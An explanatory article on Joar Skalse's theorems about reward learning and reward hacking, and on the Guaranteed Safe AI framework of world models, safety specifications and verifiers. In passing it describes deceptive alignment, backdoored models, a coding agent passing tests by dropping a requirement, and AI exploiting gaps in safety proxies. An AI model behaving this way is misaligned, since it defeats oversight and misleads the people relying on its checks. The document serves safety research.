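# Joar Skalse and Guaranteed Safe AI: from reward learning theory to world models and safety specifications

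## What had Skalse's work on reward functions shown, and how did he come to the 2024 paper?

Guaranteed safe (GS) AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proven upper limit on the probability that it causes a certain kind of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the family and proposed deriving the guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Joar Skalse, one of the two lead authors, had spent his doctorate at Oxford proving theorems about the related problem of what goes wrong when the mathematical statement of a machine's goal is slightly off. The paper cites several of these theorems as evidence that specifications tend to miss what people intended. The theorems are a natural test of the framework, since it also needs somebody to supply a good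 specification.

### Rewards, policies and learning from behaviour

The theorems are about reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over many steps. Skalse works with a world with finitely many states. In each state the system takes an action, and a transition function gives the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives the system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each history of observations, though in this setting it uses only the current state.

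A reward function R gives a numerical score, R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later scores count for less by multiplying the score at step t by γ to the power t. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the expected total of these discounted scores, and an optimal policy maximizes J(π).

Writing a good reward function by hand is hard for any complicated task. Reward learning is the alternative: inferring a reward function from data such as human choices, ratings or behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the form that uses behaviour. It is attractive because people produce far more behaviour than they produce ratings, but it needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how a person's behaviour follows from their preferences. Three such models dominate the field:

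- The person acts optimally.
- The person is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that they choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Better actions are likelier, and a larger β means fewer mistakes.
- The person maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping their behaviour random. This is the maximal causal entropy model.

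Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), brings together five papers published between 2022 and 2024. In it, he studies how much an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method could learn with unlimited data, so the negative results hold no matter how much data is collected.

### What behaviour leaves undecided

Partial identifiability means that several different reward functions fit even unlimited data. Its best-known source is potential shaping, which alters a reward function without changing the optimal policies. Suppose a world has two states, s1 and s2, and a discount factor γ = 0.9. Each state is given an arbitrary number, its potential Φ, say Φ(s1) = 0 and Φ(s2) = 10. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. The move from s1 to s2 gains 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, the move from s2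 to s1 loses 10, staying in s2 loses 1, and staying in s1 changes nothing.

This creates no net incentive to enter s2, because later losses cancel the gain of 9. A system that enters s2 and comes straight back loses 10 one step later, which is 9 after discounting. One that stays loses 1 at every later step, and those losses also total 9 after discounting. Along any path, the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence. Every policy therefore keeps its old value from s1 and loses exactly 10 from s2, so the ranking of policies does not change.

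A second harmless change, which Skalse calls S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. If an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, one can add 5 to the reward for reaching the first and subtract 5 from the reward for reaching the second.

For the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, Skalse proves that two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when some combination of shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Neither of these changes affects the ranking of policies, so if the behavioural model is right, an IRL method with unlimited data learns a reward function that ranks every policy correctly. The optimality model doesn't guarantee this, because optimal behaviour shows only which actions are best in each state, and many reward functions agree about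 those while ranking the remaining policies quite differently.

This is good news for IRL only if the learned reward is used in the same environment that produced the data. The thesis gives the example of an agent on a grid with a slippery floor. When the agent tries to step right, it is equally likely to land on the square to the right or on the squares directly above and below that one. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for the square to the right and 3 and 1 for the other two. Both average 1, so both produce the same behaviour. Once the floor is dry, the agent always lands where it aims, and the second function now penalises going right. Skalse proves more generally that if redistribution cannot be detected from a method's data, any change in the transition function, however small, removes the guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal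 policies.

Designing a learning algorithm to prefer the simple reward function to the odd one does not restore the guarantee. Any rule for choosing among reward functions that fit the data gives the same answer whichever of the two is true, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. Knowledge about which rewards people have could help in principle, though Skalse finds that most of his analysis still holds when he adds such assumptions.

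### When the model of the person is wrong

No behavioural model is exactly right, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle much of psychology. A method is misspecified when its assumptions about how its data arises are wrong, and for IRL the practical question is whether a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward function. The thesis gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this, so it covers every possible error in the model, not just a few examples.

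| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking of policies right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong value of β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong value of α |

The middle row is fairly broad and covers, for instance, a person who picks a best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. If IRL only has to find the best policy in the original environment, the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong about much of human psychology and still work.

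If the method assumes a slightly wrong discount factor (how much the person discounts the future) or a slightly wrong transition function (how the world responds to actions), none of the three models can guarantee even the right optimal policies. Potential shaping shows why. Suppose a person can go from s0 to s2 either directly or through s1. Adding 900 to the reward for the first step of the longer route and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second makes no difference to someone with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. For someone with γ = 0.91, the same change makes the longer route worse by 10, which may be enough to reverse the choice. Larger changes of this kind give a larger distortion, and the first person's behaviour can never rule them out.

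These results show that the data cannot rule out a large error, but they do not establish how often such an error would occur with real people and algorithms. The lack of a guarantee is already a problem for someone who wants to certify a system.

### Why an imperfect reward is nearly always hackable

If the learned reward will not match the true one exactly, perhaps it only needs to be safe to pursue. The thesis gives the example of a chess program that maximises the number of pieces it captures. Such a program may accept a high probability of losing the game if it can capture enough pieces, so training a good player on this reward could make it worse. Skalse calls two reward functions unhackable if switching from one policy to another never increases the first reward while decreasing the second. This condition is weaker than requiring both rewards to rank all policies identically, because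 one may score two policies equally where the other scores them differently.

Skalse proves that, when all policies are considered, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The reason is geometric. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often, with discounting, the policy makes each possible transition. This makes each policy a point in space and each reward function a direction, and a policy's value is how far its point lies along that direction. If two rewards point in different directions, some movement through the space raises value under one and lowers it under the other. Because policies can mix actions in any proportions, at least one policy always has room around it for that movement, so there is always a pair of policies in which one is better under the first reward and worse under the second.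 A system with only a handful of policies to choose from might have no such pair, but a capable system has a very large choice.

### How much value a small error can cost

Since exact agreement is not achievable, it matters how bad a given error is. Comparing two reward functions number by number does not measure this. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing how policies are ranked. A very small reward function and its negative are numerically close, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

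To fix this, Skalse and his co-authors built a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison). They first remove whatever shaping and redistribution could have added to each reward, then rescale what is left to a standard size, and finally measure the distance between the results. In the version the thesis mostly uses, the distance runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for rewards that rank them in the opposite order.

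The main theorem concerns regret, the value lost by following the wrong reward. Let R1 be the true reward and R2 the learned one, with values J1 and J2, and suppose that someone replaces policy π1 with a policy π2 that R2 rates at least as highly. Then

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U × (max J1 − min J1) × d(R1, R2),

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. If U were 2 and the distance 0.05, the switch could cost at most a tenth of the gap between the best and worst policies. A matching lower bound says that a large distance always allows a proportionally large loss for some pair of policies. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so there is little room for a better one.

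The bound holds for one transition function and one discount factor, and it is useful only if the distance is known to be small. IRL often cannot guarantee that. With any error in the assumed discount factor or transition function, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse, because a person who barely cares about an outcome behaves almost the same as one who barely cares in the opposite direction. Skalse plays this last result down somewhat because the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which he thinks are unlikely in practice.

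The same geometry explains Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it is optimised. Karwowski, Hayman, Bai and colleagues (2024), including Skalse, studied it in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. If the proxy reward and the true reward point in roughly similar directions, optimising the proxy raises both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can raise the proxy further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

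The paper derives a stopping rule from this picture. Suppose the true reward lies within a known angle θ of the proxy. As long as the direction of travel stays within 90° − θ of the proxy, it stays within 90° of the true reward, so the true value cannot fall. Training should stop when that condition fails. The rule requires knowing θ, and it may stop training while gains are still available.

### From the theorems to the 2024 paper

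None of this work required a world model or a verifier, and the 2024 paper did not grow directly out of the thesis. According to its acknowledgements, it came out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, three prominent AI researchers, and David "davidad" Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, realised how similar their separate research agendas were. Dalrymple and colleagues call this "a key causal factor in this paper's creation". Skalse was not one of the four, but he had already written with Russell on partial identifiability, and his doctoral supervisor, Alessandro Abate, was another of the paper's authors. Either connection may explain how he joined the project.

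The paper names Dalrymple and Skalse as lead drafters and authors, with equal contributions. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Sanjit Seshia, Steve Omohundro and Christian Szegedy are core authors. Nine more people contributed, including Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, who led the coordination. The paper lists seven earlier proposals as the central examples of GS AI, from Szegedy, Wing, Seshia, Russell, Tegmark with Omohundro, Dalrymple, and Bengio. Skalse had no such proposal of his own. His reward theory appears mainly in the argument for why the problem is hard, and again in the claim that safety specifications can express things that reward functions typically cannot.

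Skalse keeps the two lines of work apart in his thesis. He lists the 2024 paper under "Noteworthy Unpublished Work" and thanks most of its authors for research done alongside the doctorate but outside his core topic. This separation concerns the contents of the thesis and doesn't imply distance from the paper, which he puts first among the highlights on his profile at the forum LessWrong.

On 28 February 2025 he returned to reward theory with eight posts on the forum, giving reasons close to those of the 2024 paper. He wants explicit, quantitative safety guarantees that rest on assumptions other people can audit, and he doubts that experiments alone can provide adequate assurance for very powerful systems. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers, might one day provide that assurance, but he thought it was moving too slowly. In these posts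 he prefers to use learning theory to prove that a method converges to a good reward function, or to prove limits on the loss if it does not.

He also answers the objection that reward functions matter less now that language models learn mostly from human text. He argues that imitation limits a system to what people already know how to do. To go well beyond human ability, in chess or anything else, a system needs something like a reward to maximise, and then it matters a great deal whether that reward is right. He thought a mathematical theory of how to specify goals could be ready in one to three years if other researchers gave it a bit more attention. He was clear that the theory would not settle whether a trained system adopts the goal people give it.

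As of April 2026, those eight were the latest posts on Skalse's forum list, which had nothing on world models or safety specifications after his May 2024 announcement of the paper.

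## What does the framework propose, and how does it produce a guarantee?

Developers of advanced AI systems mostly judge safety by running evaluations and having "red-teamers" try to make the system misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that this testing finds real faults. But they argue that it gives no reliable measure of the faults it misses, so it cannot support the confidence in safety that people expect for aircraft or nuclear power plants.

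### Why testing falls short

OpenAI spent several months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Deliberate sabotage is even harder to find, because someone with access to a model's training can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

Tests can yield an estimated failure rate if one adds assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. This inference is loose, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. It also assumes that future conditions will resemble the test. If other drivers get used to autonomous cars and start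 driving more aggressively around them, the estimate no longer applies.

The assumption is especially doubtful for a capable AI system, because it may be able to tell a test from real use. In deceptive alignment, a system with goals of its own behaves well during an evaluation to pass it. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

Tests also cover only what somebody thought to check. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the result passed its tests. A formal proof would not catch this either if nobody had written the requirement down, but it would show that the written requirements hold for every input.

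Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently risky systems to show positively that the risk is low. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They would keep testing, which can give fairly strong bounds when engineers understand how a system's parts fail. If two sensors each miss a pedestrian at most once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million times. But any such bound depends on assumptions about the conditions of use, and Dalrymple and colleagues think it is better to put those assumptions into an explicit model.

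### The definition

In the paper's definition of a GS AI system, the "system" includes the hardware and software around the AI. The specification, verifier and world model behind its guarantee must meet three conditions:

- The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.
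- The world model covers all future effects that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of allowing too many possibilities.

An appendix turns this into mathematics. Let A be the set of actions open to the AI, S the set of possible states of the world, and O the set of observations the AI can receive. A GS AI system then consists of four objects:

- The policy π is the same kind of rule as in Skalse's theorems, except that it may use the whole history of observations and actions.
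- The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. In symbols, m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), where Δ stands for "probability distributions over" and P for "sets of".
- The safety specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number ψ(π, m) from 0 to 1, for instance the probability of a collision.
- The verifier V is an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, m). Its answer can be a range of numbers if it cannot find the exact value.

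The system qualifies if the verifier's answer lies in a permissible set, such as all numbers up to 0.05.

An ordinary probabilistic model returns one distribution, which forces its builders to name a probability even when they have no good basis for it. In this framework, m returns a set of distributions, so they can include every distribution they consider possible without saying which is likelier. The set represents nondeterminism, and a guarantee has to hold for every distribution in it. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. It suggests treating human behaviour as nondeterministic instead, so that the model lists the things a person might do and the guarantee has to cover each one.

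A specification doesn't need a world model if it only concerns the AI's inputs and outputs, for example "never send the motors a speed above two metres per second". But most harms depend on what happens after the AI produces an output. The command "cross the road now" is safe on an empty street and dangerous in traffic, so predicting its outcome requires a model of the street. The model only has to describe the parts of the world that the specification depends on.

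### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot plans a route through a town, and the specification concerns only collisions at road crossings. The exact probability of a collision is unknown, but the builders are confident that it lies between 0.001 and 0.004 per crossing. For the action "cross", the world model therefore returns a set with one distribution for each probability in that range. The specification ψ gives the highest probability of a collision during the trip that is consistent with the world model, and the permissible set runs from 0 to 0.05.

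On a route with ten crossings, the worst case is a collision probability of 0.004 at each crossing. The robot gets through one crossing safely with probability 0.996 and through all ten with probability 0.996^10 = 0.961. The worst-case probability of a collision on the route is therefore 0.039, and the verifier approves it. With twenty crossings, that probability rises to 1 − 0.996^20 = 0.077, and the verifier rejects the route. The longest route it would approve has twelve crossings.

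In the model, the probability is at most 0.004 at each crossing, whatever happened at the earlier ones. The probability over ten crossings is therefore at most 0.04, even if the crossings aren't independent. This bound is enough to justify approving the ten-crossing route, so the verifier doesn't need to calculate the exact probability.

Using the range instead of its midpoint changes the decision. The midpoint, 0.0025, gives a risk of 0.049 for twenty crossings, so the robot would be allowed to go. Because the verifier is cautious, it sometimes refuses safe trips. If the true probability is 0.001, the risk of twenty crossings is only 0.020.

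### Why the AI can remain a black box

The robot's planner could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier needs only the route, which together with the world model determines the risk. In general, Dalrymple and colleagues let the verifier check either the AI itself or its output, and nothing is put into use without approval. They also think a world model may be easier to understand than a skilled policy, much as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. They add that whether this holds in a given field is an empirical question.

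When he announced the paper in May 2024, Skalse wrote that the strategy does not require anyone to solve interpretability, but could solve the "inner alignment problem" of getting a trained system to adopt the intended goal, and could rule out deceptive alignment. The reasoning is that a deceptive system can behave well during tests and differently later. A proof also covers those later situations, so a harmful plan fails the check whatever the system's motive.

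This is convincing for harms that the specification names and the world model can represent. It gives no protection against other harms, and a deceptive system would have a reason to look for them.

### Where the world model comes from

Engineers can write a model by hand, as they have done for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. This gives the clearest view of the assumptions, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that it can work for an AI that deals directly with human users or the world economy. They expect those cases to need machine learning or another automatic method.

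Language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program (a program whose steps include random choices). The AI would do most of the work, and people could read and audit the result. The main difficulty is likely to be making the world model's predictions accurate.

Bayesian learning starts from many candidate theories of how the world works and calculates P(T | D), the probability of each theory T given the data D. Many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, and keeping several theories protects against this. The exact calculation is usually far too large, so the proposal is to approximate it. One method trains a neural network to sample theories in proportion to their probability. Another, sequential Monte Carlo, tracks many theories in parallel and updates them as data comes in. Both should get closer to the right answer as computing power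 increases.

The most ambitious route is to prove that a simplified model is a "sound abstraction" of physical law, which means roughly that it allows for everything the laws allow. Anything proved safe in the model is then safe under the laws too. This would take an immense amount of computation, and physics would still not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

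Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked:

| Level | World model | Routes that might reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and the design | |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature | Bayesian learning, programs by language models |
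| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Programs by language models |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | Physics, hand-built models, possibly the two learned routes with extra checks |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Hand-built models |

At level 5, a system is safe in every possible world, so it needs no assumptions about the actual one. This makes level 5 the opposite of level 0, though the two sound similar. Level 5 may be achievable for a sensor, but hardly for anything involving people. One system can combine levels, with a strict model of its own machinery and a looser one of its social surroundings. The paper has a similar scale for specifications, from none to a complete account of everything people might want.

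### How strong the verifier has to be

The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and ordinary testing fills much of its lower half:

| Level | What the verifier does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests that allows comparison between systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random for wider coverage |
| 4 | Uses black-box fuzzing: a tool adapts its inputs to the system's responses in order to make it fail |
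| 5 | Uses white-box fuzzing, which also looks at the system's internal states |
| 6 | Uses probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6, searching first where trouble is likeliest |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be a proof that it is zero |
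| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only levels 8 to 10 give what "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls strong guarantees. Every real check has to stop at some point, and a level 7 verifier gives no way of knowing how much it has left unchecked by then, while a level 8 verifier does.

The definition of GS AI is looser than this. It allows an "asymptotic guarantee", one that holds in the limit of unlimited computation, so a system could count as guaranteed safe with a verifier at level 6 or 7. Anyone relying on the label would need to check which level of verifier was used.

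The step from 9 to 10 matters less when the verifier produces a formal proof. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. People can then rely on the proof without understanding it, as long as they trust the checker.

This is much harder to do for a large neural network than for a robot's route. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" discusses replacing the network with an abstraction that is easier to analyse, and splitting a proof about the whole system into proofs about its parts. Another possibility is to replace some networks with conventional software that an AI has written and a verifier can check.

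### Monitoring and backup

A guarantee relative to a world model is only as reliable as the model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring for signs that the model is wrong while the AI runs. If such signs appear, the system switches the AI off. For the delivery robot, a monitor might count near misses and check for conditions outside the model, such as ice.

Switching a machine off can make things worse, as when a robot stops halfway across a road or a car's controller shuts down at speed. The framework therefore calls for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state. The proposal for self-driving cars is to give the backup its own, smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions, so that it can still work when the main model fails.

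Operators can also have the verifier approve the AI for a fixed period, rather than prove it safe forever. When the period ends, the AI needs a new approval or moves to a safe mode. Shorter periods make the proofs easier, but the risk still accumulates. Fifty ten-crossing trips, each within the robot's limit of 0.05, could have a combined collision probability of up to 87%, so whoever sets the limit has to account for the number of trips.

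### What AI theorem provers have changed by late 2026

In 2024 the verifier looked like a serious bottleneck, because proving even fairly simple properties of software took highly specialised labour. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of this work. They described a training loop in which one model translates mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language and another tries to prove the translated statements. Both models then train on the successes.

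Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make formal verification mainstream, partly because an AI's mistakes in proofs do little damage. If a language model produces a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

In 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its Claude model wrote the proof in 11 days, though people had expected the work to take years. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's technical report, humans wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

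In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) followed with a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The formal proof had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places.

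Proofs about software are closer to what the framework needs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, the method converted existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved the absence of memory errors for every input up to 64 megabytes. The process also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. This moves these programs from level 4 or 5 to level 9 on the scale above, and it supports the framework's position on testing.

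*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

The 2024 plan described a prover that would learn only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a proof checker, so that it would know little about the outside world. Anthropic instead used a general-purpose research model for Fermat. A sound checker makes this less worrying because it rejects a bad proof from any source, but it doesn't protect against an AI that writes a misleading statement for itself to prove.

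People therefore still have to check what a proof proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. A natural-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false in Lean because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that error because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is harder to notice. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

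The checking software can have faults too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits found that two ways of running the same Lean function gave different answers, and used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's theorem almost immediately. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days. It was outside the kernel, the core that checks proofs, and the false proof depended on an extra axiom, which anyone could see by using Lean to list the proof's axioms. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

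Unlike a proof of Fermat's theorem, a proof about a physical system relies on a model that may not match the system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes the match between the verified model and the real system in its test of whether a proof is good evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

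A wrong model is also harder to notice in a safety proof than in pure mathematics. The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the catalogue. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the agents proved it, since a wrong catalogue would probably have made the theorem false. A successful safety proof gives no such evidence that its model is right. If someone entered the robot's upper limit as 0.0004 instead of 0.004, every step of the proof would still be correct, and the verifier would calculate a risk of 0.008 for twenty crossings and approve the trip.

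## Does a formal safety specification avoid the problems of reward functions?

A guarantee does not cover harms that its specification leaves out, and Skalse's theorems describe such gaps in reward functions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that safety specifications differ from reward functions in two ways. A specification can state requirements that reward functions typically cannot, and a system can satisfy it completely. But someone still has to define "harm" mathematically, and many of the problems with reward functions recur at that step.

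### What reward functions cannot express

A standard reward function is Markovian, meaning that its score for each step depends only on that step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three groups of tasks that such functions mostly cannot express. By their standard, a reward function expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the order the task calls for. This is much harder than getting only the best policy right, but the order of the others matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one.

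A designer might have one reward for safety and another for usefulness, and want the system to be as useful as possible once safety has reached a threshold. Skalse and Abate prove that one reward function can replace several only if the task amounts to maximising a weighted sum of them. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in usefulness can make up for safety falling below the threshold. No single reward function can therefore express this task, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy already meets the threshold. I think this result is the most relevant to GS AI, because a verifier that approves only policies below a risk limit imposes the same kind of threshold.

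Other tasks call for caution. Someone may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward function can reproduce this effect on the total reward if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. The proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, and exceptions exist in environments where only some sequences can happen.

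The last group, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what a system could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which a robot can obey without ever going back. A designer who knows a building could list the rooms whose doors lock behind the robot and penalise entering them. If somebody later changes a lock, the list is wrong, even though the instruction hasn't changed. They prove that some reward function can express a modal task in any one environment, but that no single reward function can express it in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment.

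This limitation matters less for GS AI than for ordinary reinforcement learning, because a computer could work out the list of rooms from the world model that GS AI already has. But that model usually allows several possibilities, and a list that is right for one may be wrong for another. Putting the instruction itself into the specification is simpler.

Modal requirements also suit the backup systems that the framework calls for. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the project's side, describes a design in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the machine to safety after the next two steps. If this check fails, the backup takes over. The verifier doesn't have to evaluate everything the main AI does, but somebody still has to define which states are safe.

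*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Subramani, Williams, Skalse and others, compared 17 ways of stating objectives and found none that can express everything the others can and is also straightforward to optimise. Linear temporal logic, for example, builds statements about sequences of events from terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It can express "press button A only a finite number of times", which a reward function cannot, but it cannot express that pressing A is better than pressing B and B better than C, which a reward function can.

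The definition of GS AI doesn't require any particular one of these languages. The difficulty moves to the verifier, which must handle whichever language the designers choose, and to the method used to find a policy that passes verification.

### A limit that a policy can reach

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to be bounded, so that once a system fully satisfies them, optimising further has no benefit. If the limit on the probability of harm is 0.05, a policy at 0.04 already meets it, and there is no benefit in finding strange ways to lower the measure to 0.001. Reward maximisation has no stopping point of this kind, which leaves it exposed to Goodhart's law.

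This removes the pressure to maximize the safety measure, but not the pressure to do well at the task. If developers also train the AI to be as useful as possible, it will search for the most useful policy among all those the specification permits, including any unsafe ones permitted by mistake.

One response is to limit the task as well. *A list of core AI safety problems* outlines this idea for Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple first led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The plan is to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a handful of bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, rather than everything of value. That would leave more time to work on the harder problem of aligning AI with human values in general. Limiting the task gives the AI less reason to look for gaps in the specification but doesn't remove them.

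### Turning harm into mathematics

Some requirements are fairly concrete. When Skalse announced the paper, his examples included requirements that an AI not copy itself to external computers, modify its own source code or communicate outside certain channels. Harm to people is much harder to define.

An appendix to the paper gives a causal definition of harm. Without the causal condition, a rule that counted every medical emergency near a delivery robot as harm would include a pedestrian's heart attack that the robot didn't cause. On a causal approach, roughly, the system does harm when its action makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Checking this requires a world model that can predict what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

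Whether an outcome counts as harm also depends on what it is compared with. If a robot fails to deliver medicine, the patient is worse off than after a successful delivery, but perhaps no worse off than if the robot had never existed. Whoever writes the specification has to choose between these comparisons. They also need a measure of how well off people are, so the specification still depends on human values.

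The paper's scale for specifications runs from level 0 to level 7, which is a complete account of what people want. A ban on self-copying requires far less than level 7, but a definition of harm that covers every way of making someone worse off comes much closer.

In practice, developers would use a proxy for harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law applies to such proxies. In an example with invented numbers, an AI can choose among three policies, and the verifier approves any policy whose measured harm is at most 0.05.

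| Policy | True harm | Simple proxy | Cautious proxy | Task value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: does the task in the ordinary way | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 10 |
| B: does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: exploits a gap in the simple proxy | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 14 |

With the simple proxy, all three policies pass, and an AI that maximises task value chooses C, whose true harm is eight times the limit. The simple proxy is off by only 0.01 for the two policies people would have thought of, so checking it against those would not have revealed the problem.

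The cautious proxy blocks C, but it also blocks A, so the only approved policy is to do nothing. Raising the limit to 0.06 would allow A and still block C. The guarantee would then be weaker, because it would only be that the true harm is at most 0.06.

A safety proxy therefore only needs to avoid understating the harm of policies that pass. Every approved policy is then safe, however hard the AI searches. This is a weaker requirement than Skalse's condition that two rewards be unhackable. Suppose two further policies have true harms of 0.01 and 0.04, and the proxy rates them at 0.05 and 0.045. Switching from the first to the second lowers the estimated harm but raises the true harm, so the proxy is hackable, but both policies stay within the limit. The impossibility theorem for unhackable rewards does not rule out a proxy like this, though it may reject many useful policies.

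### Learning the specification from people

Developers could train a model on people's judgements of harm instead of writing a measure of harm by hand. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, this brings back the ambiguity of reward learning and its sensitivity to wrong assumptions, and it is hard to tell what a trained network has learned.

A learned measure can also fail after doing very well on test data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), which Skalse wrote with Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and others, studies this failure in reward functions. It happens because optimisation changes which behaviour occurs. Suppose a model of harm is exactly right about ordinary behaviour but rates policy C's behaviour at 0.01 instead of 0.40, and that such behaviour makes up one in 1,000 examples. The average error is then only 0.00039. Once an AI adopts policy C, the average error rises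 to 0.39.

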